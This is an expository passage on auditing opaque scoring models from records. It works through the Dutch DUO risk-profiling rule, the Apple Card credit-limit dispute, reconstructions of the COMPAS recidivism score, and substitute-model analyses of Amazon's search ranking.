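Clusters are easiest to assess when the model's formula is known, as in a Dutch case. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the government agency for education, used a simple rule to help choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for those living away from home. The rule used three features, giving higher risk scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high score,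 although the rule did not use their background. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used the records of 214,599 students from 2014 to test whether clustering could have revealed the problem without data on anyone's background. Their tool starts with all the students in one cluster. At each step, it takes the cluster in which the outcome (whether the rule classed a student as high risk) varies most and splits it in two by the students' features. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small.

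The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 and kept the one that best separated the clusters on a standard index. They also treated each feature's values as unordered categories, so a student in the 15–18 age group counts as equally far from one in the 19–20 group and one in the 25–50 group.

The tool returned three clusters, in which the rule had classed 3, 19 and 50 per cent of the students as high risk. National statistics suggested that about 41 per cent of the students in the cluster with the most high-risk classifications had a non-European migration background, against 17 and 10 per cent in the others. The clustering had therefore picked out many of the people whom the rule put at a disadvantage.

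The clusters were a poorer guide to the rule itself. Students in the high-risk cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents, which fits the rule. But they were also more often 15 to 18 or 25 to 50 years old. Someone who knew only the clusters might conclude that the rule penalised students over 25, when it gave younger students the higher scores. The older students may have ended up in the cluster because of their education and address, and a distance that ignores the order of the age groups doesn't help keep them apart from the youngest.

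Holstege and colleagues checked the clusters on the fifth of the data they had set aside and found statistically significant differences in the share of high-risk students. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the check doesn't test any explanation of them. The researchers describe the clusters as a starting point for assessment by human experts.

### Mapper

Mapper, a method from topological data analysis (the study of the shape of data), combines bands and clusters and draws the result as a network. *MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The user first picks a function, called the lens, that gives each row a number. For an audit, this could be the model's score. Mapper divides the range of the lens into overlapping intervals and clusters the rows within each interval. Each cluster becomes a point in the network, and Mapper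 links two points if their clusters share at least one row.

Suppose three applicants score 620, 650 and 680, and each is similar to the next in age and income. If the auditor uses the intervals 610–660 and 640–690, the first contains the applicants who scored 620 and 650, and the second contains those who scored 650 and 680. Each pair forms a cluster, and Mapper links the two clusters because they share the applicant who scored 650. If the auditor instead uses 610–640 and 640–690, the applicant who scored 620 is alone, the other two form a cluster, and Mapper adds no link.

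A link therefore means that at least one row fell into both clusters. The applicants at the two ends of a chain of linked clusters may have little in common, and the model may have scored the two groups by different rules, so a chain does not necessarily show a gradual change in how the model scores people.

A Mapper user chooses the lens, the number of intervals, the amount of overlap and the clustering method, which usually needs a distance. Solunke and colleagues note that many intervals or little overlap can break the network into many loosely connected points, while too much overlap connects nearly everything. They warn that unsuitable settings misrepresent the data, and they propose automatically selecting settings that produce a stable network. Selecting for stability guards against a network that breaks up after a small adjustment. It doesn't find the right weights for age and income,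 because a distance with the wrong weights can also produce a stable network.

Mapper suits auditors who cannot inspect a model's internals. *Machine Learning Model Explanation Apparatus and Methods*, a patent from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes a version that uses only a model's inputs and outputs and divides the rows in a way designed for machine-learning predictions. Researchers with internal access can apply similar methods to a network's activations.

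Another version, which Solunke and her co-authors build on, clusters rows by their feature attributions instead of their features. Attributions are all in units of the score, so the auditor no longer has to weigh euros against years. But the groups can only be as good as the attributions. In the blog post *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, tested SHAP, LIME and two other methods on artificial data with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so they knew the true ranking of the features. When the features were independent, all four methods recovered this ranking almost perfectly. When the median correlation between features was about 0.20, typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order.

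Some of this loss may come from the models rather than the methods. The test compared the methods' rankings with the formula that generated the outcome, but the methods were explaining models trained on that outcome. If a model trained on correlated features depends on them differently than the formula does, a correct explanation of the model will disagree with the formula.

### Matched pairs and the Apple Card

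A matched pair is two rows that agree on everything except one feature being studied, such as sex. The auditor decides which features have to agree and how closely. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) contrasts two ways of comparing people. In classic experiments on hiring discrimination, researchers send out the same résumé and vary only the applicant's apparent gender or race. Many audits of algorithms instead compare groups as they are, with all their differences. A pair taken from records falls between the two, because the auditor can match it on every column in the table but not on anything else the model received.

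A dispute over the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019, began with a matched pair, a husband and wife. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson called the card sexist and complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Fortune (2019) reported his argument that the couple shared their assets and that she had the higher credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate bank accounts, credit card accounts or assets (tweet reproduced in The Loop's *A tweet about Apple Card leads to a probe of Goldman Sachs*, 2019).

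These couples compared features of a household, such as joint tax returns, shared accounts and common property. They seemed to match on everything that mattered except sex, and some readers accepted the match. *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020) called the Hanssons' profiles "relatively similar" and concluded that Apple did not treat similar people similarly. The paper describes a hypothetical auditor who would set credit limits by credit score and punctual payment alone, which amounts to a distance that gives every other feature zero weight.

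The bank, however, assessed individuals. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from each other, and credit histories that differed in ways they had not considered. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders use such histories to predict how someone will manage credit. When the department asked the bank to explain individual decisions, the bank also cited debt, income, missed payments and the share of available credit in use.

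The couples may also have compared credit scores that the bank did not use. The department points out that there are many types of credit score and that lenders also calculate their own. A woman could have a higher score than her husband on one scale and a lower one on the bank's.

For a wider comparison, the department used regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate the difference between women's and men's outcomes after allowing for other features. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or not. It criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. At the time, the law required lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit, so the applicants had no easy way to learn which features set them apart.

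The finding does not settle the case that started the dispute. In *About the Apple Card*, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that she had had credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, had never paid late and had no debts. Apple's representatives told her that it was "just the algorithm" and later raised her limit to match his. On the features she lists, her record was at least as good as his. The department's report gives examples of differences between spouses without naming the couples, so it does not explain why her limit was so much lower. Someone with no debts may have the kind of thin credit history the report describes, but nothing public shows whether this was the reason.

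The regression, too, depends on what the auditor chooses to match. Comparing women and men with equivalent credit histories tests whether the bank treated them alike. It cannot detect a disadvantage already present in the histories, for example because couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name. The department acknowledges that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even if a lender uses them lawfully. An auditor who didn't match on credit history would detect that disadvantage, but could no longer tell whether the bank had added to it.

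Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis with a different match, because the report does not list the variables in the regression and the department refused to release the applicants' data. In a June 2022 letter reprinted in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023), the department justified its refusal by citing Goldman Sachs's competitive position, the confidentiality of bank investigations and the applicants' privacy. The paper also quotes a journalist who argued that the department's method fell far short of modern auditing standards.

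Writing after the investigation, Cickovic and Serafino still introduce the case as one in which women appeared to receive lower limits than men with similar profiles. They do not mention what the department found about those profiles.

### Using groups and recognising bad ones

Groups are useful for deciding where to look. The Dutch clusters reduced more than 200,000 students to three profiles, one of which clearly needed investigation. The Apple Card pairs, whatever the reason for the gap, led a regulator to examine the bank's decisions. Groups can also help an auditor spot a row whose score is far from its neighbours' scores, or choose which applicants to alter first if query access becomes available later. For these purposes, a group only has to show something worth investigating, so an auditor can try several distances and follow up on the results of each.

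Before inferring the model's reasons from a group, the auditor should repeat the grouping with each feature's weight halved and doubled, or with the bin edges shifted, and note which rows stay together. Among the three applicants above, A is grouped with a different applicant when the weight of age changes, so an explanation that relies on A and B being alike is supported only by the auditor's choice of weight.

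Rows can pass this check even if the model scored them for different reasons. For example, the lender's applicants aged 24 and 25 would almost certainly pass, although the lender applies a different rule to each.

Another warning sign is a pair of identical rows with different scores. Suppose two applicants are both 34 and both earn €42,000, but one scored 678 and the other 590. Any formula that uses only age and income must give them the same score. The best compromise is 634, which is 44 points off for each applicant. This suggests that the model received information that is not in the table.

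The auditor should first rule out simpler causes. The lender may have updated the model between the two applications, the model may have a random element, or the table may contain rounded values where the model received exact ones. Even if an unseen feature is the cause, the auditor cannot identify it from the two rows. In the Apple Card case, for example, husbands and wives matched on the household features they compared, but their credit limits differed by a factor of 10 or 20. The couples were right that they differed in some other way. Several thought the difference was sex, while the department pointed to individual credit histories.

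A table without pairs of rows that have identical features but different scores may still lack a feature. Identical rows are rare when there are many columns, and an unseen feature may have the same value in both rows. Grouping can also hide the pairs that do exist. Score bands put rows scoring 678 and 590 into different groups, and a distance that includes the score pushes them apart. Binning a feature creates false pairs. A 30-year-old and a 39-year-old become identical once both are "30–39", and their scores may differ because of their ages. The auditor should therefore search the raw table for identical rows before forming groups.

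## Reconstructing the COMPAS risk score from public records

An auditor can try to work out the formula behind a model's scores. Journalists and researchers have attempted this with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), does not publish the formula, and the outsiders who studied it had only records to work from.

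A COMPAS assessment uses a questionnaire to collect up to 137 variables, including details of the person's criminal record and circumstances. One variable, for example, is how hard they find it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software calculates a raw score, which can take any value, and compares it with the scores of a local population to produce a whole number from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The *general score* rates the risk of any new crime, and the *violent score* rates the risk of new violent crimes.

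The records come from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent, so some rows join a person's score to the wrong criminal history.

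### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica wanted to know whether black defendants received higher scores than white defendants who were otherwise alike. It used *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, in this case the probability of a medium or high score (5 or more). The features were race, sex, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, whether the person was arrested again within two years, and age in three bins (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

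In the regression on 6,172 defendants, the weights were 0.477 for being black, 0.269 for each prior offence and 1.308 for being under 25. ProPublica concluded that, after allowing for the other features, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. For the violent score, the figure was 77 per cent.

The 45 per cent figure applies to one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend, the formula gives an 18 per cent chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same record it gives 26 per cent, 45 per cent more. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 per cent, so the black man's is about 26 per cent higher. The weight of 0.477 is the same in both comparisons, but its effect on the probability depends on the other features.

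This regression is ProPublica's formula, not Northpointe's. Race is not among the inputs that Northpointe lists for COMPAS, so if the score depends on race, it does so through proxies, such as answers about work and schooling. ProPublica's formula also includes arrests in the two years after the software calculated the score, which the software could not have used.

An auditor can only treat the weight of 0.477 as a sign that COMPAS relies on proxies for race if the three age bins capture the effect of age well enough and the regression includes every legitimate input that differs between black and white defendants.

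### How a wrong form for age can give race a weight

Suppose an invented risk score is 100 − 2 × age and uses nothing else. An auditor who doesn't know this has the records of eight defendants, all in the bin from 25 to 45:

| | Ages | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26, 28, 30, 40 | 48, 44, 40, 20 | 38 |
| White defendants | 30, 40, 42, 44 | 40, 20, 16, 12 | 22 |

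A regression on the age bin and race treats all eight defendants as the same age, so it gives race a weight of 16 points, the full difference between the two groups' average scores. With exact ages in the regression, the weight of race would be zero, because the 30-year-olds scored 40 and the 40-year-olds scored 20 regardless of race.

Exact ages are not enough if the auditor assumes the wrong shape. Suppose another invented score falls quickly with age at first and then more slowly. It is 60 at age 20, 30 at age 30 and 20 at age 40, whatever the defendant's race. The table contains two black defendants, aged 20 and 40, and two white defendants, both aged 30. An auditor who assumes that age has a straight-line effect will find this formula:

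score = 90 − 2 × age + 10 if the defendant is black

A model that fits a straight line to age and includes ten points for race reproduces all four scores exactly, so the auditor has no errors to investigate. But the ten points make up for a bend in the relationship between age and the score, which the straight line cannot follow. The average age is 30 in both groups, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem either.

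In both examples, the black and white defendants differ in age, as they did in Broward County, where the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Whether ProPublica's bins had a similar effect depends on how COMPAS uses age, which ProPublica did not know.

### The formula in the developer's guide

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to find out. They began with the guide that Northpointe publishes for the people who use COMPAS, which gives the raw violent score as a weighted sum. In simpler notation, the sum is

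−a × age − b × age at first arrest + c × history of violence + d × vocation/education + e × history of noncompliance

The letters a to e are weights whose values the guide does not give. According to this formula, the score falls linearly as age rises, and only the two age terms can lower it.

The other three terms are *subscales*, numbers that the software calculates from groups of questionnaire items. The guide lists the items in each subscale but not how the software combines them. The general score has a similar form with different subscales. Rudin and her co-authors added probation data from the county clerk to ProPublica's records, but many items were still missing:

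| Subscale | Items available | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent score |
| Vocation/education | 0 of 12 | Both scores |

The researchers therefore had the two ages, 4 of the 26 items behind the general score, and 11 of the 26 behind the violent score.

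With so many items missing, an ordinary regression can give wrong estimates even if it has the right form. If younger defendants are more often out of work and COMPAS adds points for unemployment, a regression without employment data will attribute some of those points to youth. Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica's analysis for this, along with two other attempts to explain COMPAS, including one by Tan and co-authors, whose additive model they think had the right form. (The next section describes a statistical test for missing features.) Rudin and colleagues needed a method that could find the age term without the missing items.

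### Reading the age term off the lowest scores

Their method looks only at the lowest raw score at each age. Suppose the raw score is a sum of separate terms:

raw score = f(age) + all other terms

Here f is the unknown effect of age. If the other terms can never be negative, nobody of a given age can score below f(age). If at least one person of that age also has zero on all the other terms, the lowest score at that age is exactly f(age).

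For example, suppose the age term f(30) is −1.9 and the table contains three 30-year-olds whose other terms add up to 0, 0.4 and 1.1. They score −1.9, −1.5 and −0.8, and the lowest score is f(30). The auditor does not need to know whether the 0.4 came from a prior arrest or from an answer about drugs. But if the first person were not in the table, the auditor would estimate f(30) as −1.5, which is 0.4 too high.

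Age at first arrest complicates this because it can lower the score. It lowers the score most when the person was first arrested at their current age, since that is the highest value it can take. The people with the lowest scores should therefore be first-time arrestees with no risk points from the subscales. Their scores give the sum of the age term and the contribution from age at first arrest when the two ages are equal. Rudin and colleagues treat this sum as the age term because they could not find a separate effect of age at first arrest.

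If the guide's formula were complete, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. The researchers plotted raw scores against age and found a smooth curve instead, steep for young defendants and flatter for older ones. They approximated it with straight pieces joined at *breakpoints*, the ages at which the slope changes:

| General score: age range | Age term |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
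| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

| Violent score: age range | Age term |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.77 | −0.205 × age + 1.815 |
| 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 × age − 1.114 |
| 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 × age − 2.151 |
| 47.91 and over | −0.026 × age − 2.865 |

On this estimate, each additional year of age lowers the violent score by 0.205 at age 20 and by 0.026 at age 50, about an eighth as much. The violent age term falls by 0.92 points between 18 and 24, a drop that ProPublica's formula can't capture because it puts everyone under 25 into one bin. The breakpoints come from the fit and may not appear in Northpointe's software, since a smooth curve would look much the same.

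### How secure the age curve is

The curve for the general score comes from 100 people and the curve for the violent score from 92. These people had no recorded points on any subscale item the researchers could calculate, and their current age was usually their age at first arrest. No one outside Northpointe could check whether they also scored zero on the missing items.

Rudin and colleagues give two reasons to think that the people with the lowest raw scores at each age had no points from missing items. First, at many ages, several people shared exactly the same lowest score, up to seven of them for the violent score, which would be unlikely if they had different numbers of points from missing items. Second, the lowest scores changed smoothly with age. If they included points from missing items, those points would have to vary with age in just the right way to produce a smooth curve.

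The curve might also have come from the uneven number of defendants at each age. The table has many more young people than old ones, and the lowest value in a large group tends to be lower than in a small one. To test this, the researchers refitted the curve to a sample of at most 150 people of each age, and it hardly changed.

Errors in the criminal records do limited damage to this method, because a person whose history was entered as zero by mistake would still score no lower than the age term. The researchers found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 prior arrests and 40 prior charges whose violent score was 1 out of 10. They suspect that these histories were entered incorrectly or left out of the calculation. A wrong age can put a person below the curve, and the researchers removed fewer than ten people for each score because they fell below it.

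The assumption that no other term is negative is harder to check. A tool could plausibly subtract points for a steady job or a finished education. The lowest scorers would then be people with those advantages, and the curve would reflect both age and how common the advantages are at each age. Rudin and colleagues rule this out mainly because the guide gives negative weights only to the two ages, but they reject the same guide's account of how age enters the formula. They also argue that it would be unintuitive for other inputs to lower the score, which is reasonable but is not evidence from the records.

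They also concede that the software might use age linearly, as the guide indicates, and that the bend might come from how the other inputs vary with age among real defendants. The curve would then describe the recorded scores well without being a term in the formula. They state that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses.

### Whether race still helps to predict the score

The researchers subtracted their estimate of the age term from each person's raw score. They then tried to predict the remainder from the available criminal history items and the two ages, once with race and once without. If COMPAS relied heavily on race, or on proxies for it other than age and criminal history, adding race should clearly improve the predictions.

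They did this with a linear model and three more flexible methods. Two of these combine many decision trees (random forest and boosting) and the third is a support vector machine. The table gives the typical size of the errors in raw score points, measured by the root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily:

| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
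|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosting | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the errors by between 1.7 and 3.2 per cent. Rudin and colleagues conclude that for every model with race there is an almost equally accurate one without it, and they hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. (How much reliance on race can vary among well-fitting models is a matter for the next section.)

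The result undermines the inference from "race predicts the score" to "the score depends on race", but it does not show that the difference between black and white defendants is negligible. Overall error can fall only slightly even when the difference between groups is noticeable. Suppose half the defendants are black, race is unrelated to the other features, and black defendants' remainders are 0.22 points higher on average. Adding race to a linear model would then reduce its error from 0.573 to about 0.562, as in the table. On the researchers' curve, a four-year age difference between defendants under 33 has the same 0.22-point effect.

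A difference of that size would still not show that COMPAS relies on race. It could come from the missing answers about work, schooling and drugs, or from errors in the records. The records also cannot show whether those answers are legitimate inputs or proxies for race.

The article also does not show how much of ProPublica's weight of 0.477 for race came from the age bins. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on their own version of the data, with 5,759 defendants and the same three bins, and found a slightly larger weight of 0.521. They did not report the same regression with their age curve in place of the bins. They argue that the bins are a poor approximation and that a poor approximation can produce such a weight, as in the invented examples, which is enough to make ProPublica's inference unsafe.

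The researchers' results on criminal history give reason for caution about their method. After subtracting the age term, they found only a weak relationship between the general score and prior charges, which would be surprising in a tool for predicting crime. They listed possible reasons, including flawed data and the possibility, which turned out to matter, that they had calculated the items differently from the county.

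### How much of the violent score age explains

Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, estimated that age alone explains almost 60 per cent of the variation in the COMPAS violent score, far more than criminal history, sex or race. They were concerned about sentencing because judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but a young defendant may arrive in court with a "high risk" label that is mostly due to their age.

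Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, an article for the Prison Policy Initiative, an American research and advocacy group, reports that the estimate used seven factors: age, sex, race, current charges, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior incarceration. Together they explained 72 per cent of the variation. The answers about work and education were missing here too. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds.

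Sawyer's estimate that about 60 per cent "of the risk score" is attributable to age concerns the variation in scores across defendants, so it depends on who the defendants are as well as on the formula. If they were all 30, age would explain none of the variation, although the formula would be the same. The wording is easy to misread as age's share of each person's score, but the estimate does not show how many of a particular 19-year-old's points come from being 19.

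One of the seven factors is the current charges, which neither COMPAS risk score uses, according to Rudin and colleagues. The charges can still help predict the score as a proxy for features that it does use.

Rudin and colleagues object that Stevenson and Slobogin used only linear models, although the effect of age appears to be curved, and that the missing items can distort the estimate. A curve can follow the scores at least as closely as a straight line, so correcting the shape alone could not lower the 60 per cent share that age explains by itself. The missing items are the more serious problem, because some of what looks like the effect of age may be the effect of unemployment or unfinished schooling. But both teams conclude that the score depends heavily on age.

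### Replies from the developer and other experts

The journal that published Rudin and colleagues' article invited replies from Northpointe and from five academics and researchers. Jackson and Mendoza, who replied for Northpointe, said that the guide contained a "clearly informal description" of the violent score and that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. They argued that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken this description for a complete technical one.

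The rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), points out that the supposedly informal description is an equation, and suggests that the real one might contain f(age) where the guide has age. Northpointe's reply makes this more plausible, since the company could simply have said so if its score were linear in age. But the reply doesn't confirm it, and the company did not supply the function.

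Northpointe's reply also weakens an assumption behind the reconstruction. If the guide leaves out how the software transforms age, it may also leave out a term that lowers the score for some other reason. The researchers relied on the guide when they assumed there was no such term.

Jackson and Mendoza also objected to how the researchers checked that age no longer mattered once they had subtracted the curve. The researchers had compared models with and without current age and found nearly equal errors. But the models without current age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age and could have stood in for it. The researchers replied in their rejoinder that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This does not fully answer the objection, because a feature with no effect of its own can still be a proxy for another.

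Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and a single arrest can lead to several charges. For the rejoinder, the researchers grouped charges with the same date into one arrest and plotted the general score again. The lowest scores then followed the criminal involvement items somewhat more clearly, and the researchers concluded that cleaner data might allow them to recover the effect of criminal history. At least part of the earlier weak result may therefore have arisen because they used a different feature from the one COMPAS used.

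Whether all 137 questionnaire items feed the risk score was also in dispute. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had already objected that most of them concern a person's needs, such as treatment or training, and are not inputs to the score. The rejoinder accepts that the violent score uses at most 26 of the items, but questions whether the tool needs to collect the rest, some of which are private, such as whether a person's mother was ever arrested.

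The other commentators were more concerned with how courts should use such scores. Garrett, a law professor, noted that if the formula is a trade secret, a judge understands the score no better than the defence does. Desmarais, a psychologist, thought that COMPAS received too much attention when less flawed tools were available. Ridgeway pointed out that COMPAS also assesses needs, and Bushway noted that risk models become less effective as new treatment programmes come into use.

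Chouldechova, a statistician, agreed that transparency matters but argued in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020) that a simple public formula is not enough. Risk is only one part of a decision about a defendant, and the people who decide have no equation for combining it with the other considerations. Even a perfect reconstruction of COMPAS would therefore not explain why a judge detained someone. Rudin and colleagues agreed that risk scores should not determine the decision, but replied that judges can more easily weigh a score against other information when they know what went into it.

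ProPublica published its defence of the regression in 2016, before this criticism, in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. It answered the charge that it had ignored the different reoffending rates of black and white defendants by saying that the regression had adjusted for reoffending, criminal history, age and sex. This does not answer Rudin and colleagues, because including age in a regression is not enough if age has the wrong form.

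Their rejoinder also criticises the pairs of defendants that ProPublica used to illustrate its story. In one pair, a white man with three drink-driving offences and a battery scored 1, while a black defendant with two misdemeanours scored 6. The researchers searched the county clerk's database for the white man and found only two cases with drink-driving charges, both from the same day. The apparent mismatch may therefore come from an error in the records. The two defendants may also have differed on questionnaire items that ProPublica did not have. As with the Apple Card couples, outsiders could compare people only on the information they could see.

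### The separate finding on error rates

ProPublica's best-known finding does not rest on the regression. ProPublica counted how often COMPAS was wrong about black and white defendants, using 7,214 people whom it could follow for two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

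Anyone can calculate these rates from the scores and the later arrests without knowing the formula, so a mistake about the shape of the age term cannot change them. The rates drew wide attention to the case, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness.

The error rates do not show how COMPAS calculates its scores. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. It wrongly predicted an arrest about 10 percentage points more often for black defendants than for white defendants, and wrongly predicted no arrest about 10 points more often for white defendants. The rule does not use race, but its errors were unequal because black defendants in Broward County were younger on average. The gaps for COMPAS were about twice as large, but the researchers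 cite earlier work in which a simple model based on age and prior offences had equally large gaps.

Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that the finding on error rates fails along with the regression. They reason that ProPublica must have considered a score based on age and criminal history acceptable, because it adjusted for both in the regression, but it did not adjust the error rates for them. This is an argument about which differences count as unfair. Someone who thinks a court should not wrongly label black defendants as risky twice as often as white defendants can object to the error rates even if the whole gap comes from age and criminal history.

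## Fitting substitute models to recorded scores

Rudin and colleagues looked for a single term of the COMPAS formula. Many auditors instead fit a complete model, called a *substitute model* (some papers call it a mimic or a surrogate), to imitate the black box. They train it on the table to predict the recorded scores. They then explain the substitute, often with SHAP or LIME, and report the explanation as an account of the black box.

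The approach is popular because the auditor can inspect the substitute and run it on any input. But its outputs come from the auditor's own formula. A substitute trained on the inputs (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6) will return a score for (6,2), but that score only reflects how the fitting software fills gaps in the table. More queries to the substitute give no information about the black box beyond what is in the table.

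Rawal and colleagues point out that this procedure has two sources of error. The substitute may approximate the black box poorly, and SHAP or LIME may approximate the substitute poorly. Suppose the black box is 10·x1 and the auditor has fitted 10·x2, which matches all three records. Even a perfect explanation of the substitute would then attribute the scores to x2, although the black box uses only x1.

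Suppose the substitute reproduces the lender's rule exactly, including the switch from employment to credit history at age 25. To explain a 24-year-old's score, LIME creates altered copies of the applicant, some of which may be over 25. Because it fits a single weighted sum to all the copies, it can give employment a weight between 20 and 0, which is wrong on both sides of the cut-off. An auditor can catch this error by querying the substitute directly. Errors in the substitute itself are harder to find, because the auditor can compare it with the black box only on the recorded inputs.

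### Five substitutes for Amazon's ranking

In 2021, The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, published an investigation into whether Amazon favours its own brands in search results. Its reporters could not query the ranking system, so they collected search results from the website and paired the first product in each list with the second. They trained a random forest to predict which of the two Amazon had put first. In SHAP explanations of this forest, the most important feature was whether the brand was Amazon's, followed by product reviews.

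Rawal and colleagues repeated the analysis with The Markup's forest and four alternatives: a forest with the software's default settings and three versions of logistic regression. Two of these versions penalise large weights. The L1 penalty tends to set weights to zero, while the L2 penalty only shrinks them. The table shows how often each substitute picked the right product and how it divided the total importance of 1 among the features:

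| | Forest (The Markup) | Forest (default) | Logistic | Logistic, L1 | Logistic, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Amazon brand | 0.853 | 0.255 | 0.650 | 1.000 | 0.587 |
| Product reviews | 0.055 | 0.246 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Sold by Amazon | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Star rating | 0.021 | 0.122 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Random numbers | 0.010 | 0.233 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.018 |
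| Shipped by Amazon | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Top clicked | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.022 |

All five substitute models rank the brand first, but they differ on the other features. Reviews come second in both forests, while "sold by Amazon" comes second in two of the regressions. The L1 regression uses only the brand and is the most accurate of the five, so the records give little reason to prefer one account of the other features to another.

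One column contains random numbers, which cannot have influenced Amazon's ranking. Its importance in the default forest is 0.233, nearly as high as the brand's. The importance of 0.246 for reviews in the same forest is therefore not evidence that reviews influenced the ranking.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured importance. For the forests, they measured how much each feature helped to sort the training pairs, a method that tends to favour features with many different values. For the regressions, they used the size of the weights. But they measured both forests the same way, and the brand's importance still fell from 0.853 to 0.255.

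The differences in accuracy are too small to identify the best substitute. The researchers explained the predictions for 283 pairs. If these were all the test pairs, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 amounts to eight or nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Substitutes with similar accuracy can also make different predictions. If two substitutes are each wrong about 30 of 100 pairs and their mistakes do not overlap, they will disagree about 60.

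### The range of well-fitting models

Many other models would fit the Amazon data as well as these five. Together, such models form a Rashomon set, named after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a reference model and a tolerance ε to decide which models fit well enough. A model f belongs to the set if

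loss(f) ≤ loss(reference model) + ε

where the loss measures a model's errors, for example by their average square.

Rashomon sets can be very large. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) presents methods for listing or sampling models made of simple if-then rules, and explores sets of up to 100 million models. One example uses the COMPAS data to predict whether people will reoffend, rather than their COMPAS scores. The models' accuracy ranged from about 56 to 65 per cent, but they varied widely on two measures of how equally they treated people of different races and genders. That nine-point range in accuracy is a generous tolerance, and a stricter one would leave fewer models.

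Fisher and colleagues instead look for the models in the set that rely on a feature least and most. They define a model's reliance on a feature as

reliance = loss with the feature shuffled ÷ original loss

Shuffling gives each row another row's value for the feature, which breaks the feature's link to the score. A reliance of 1 means shuffling doesn't change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means the loss doubles. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

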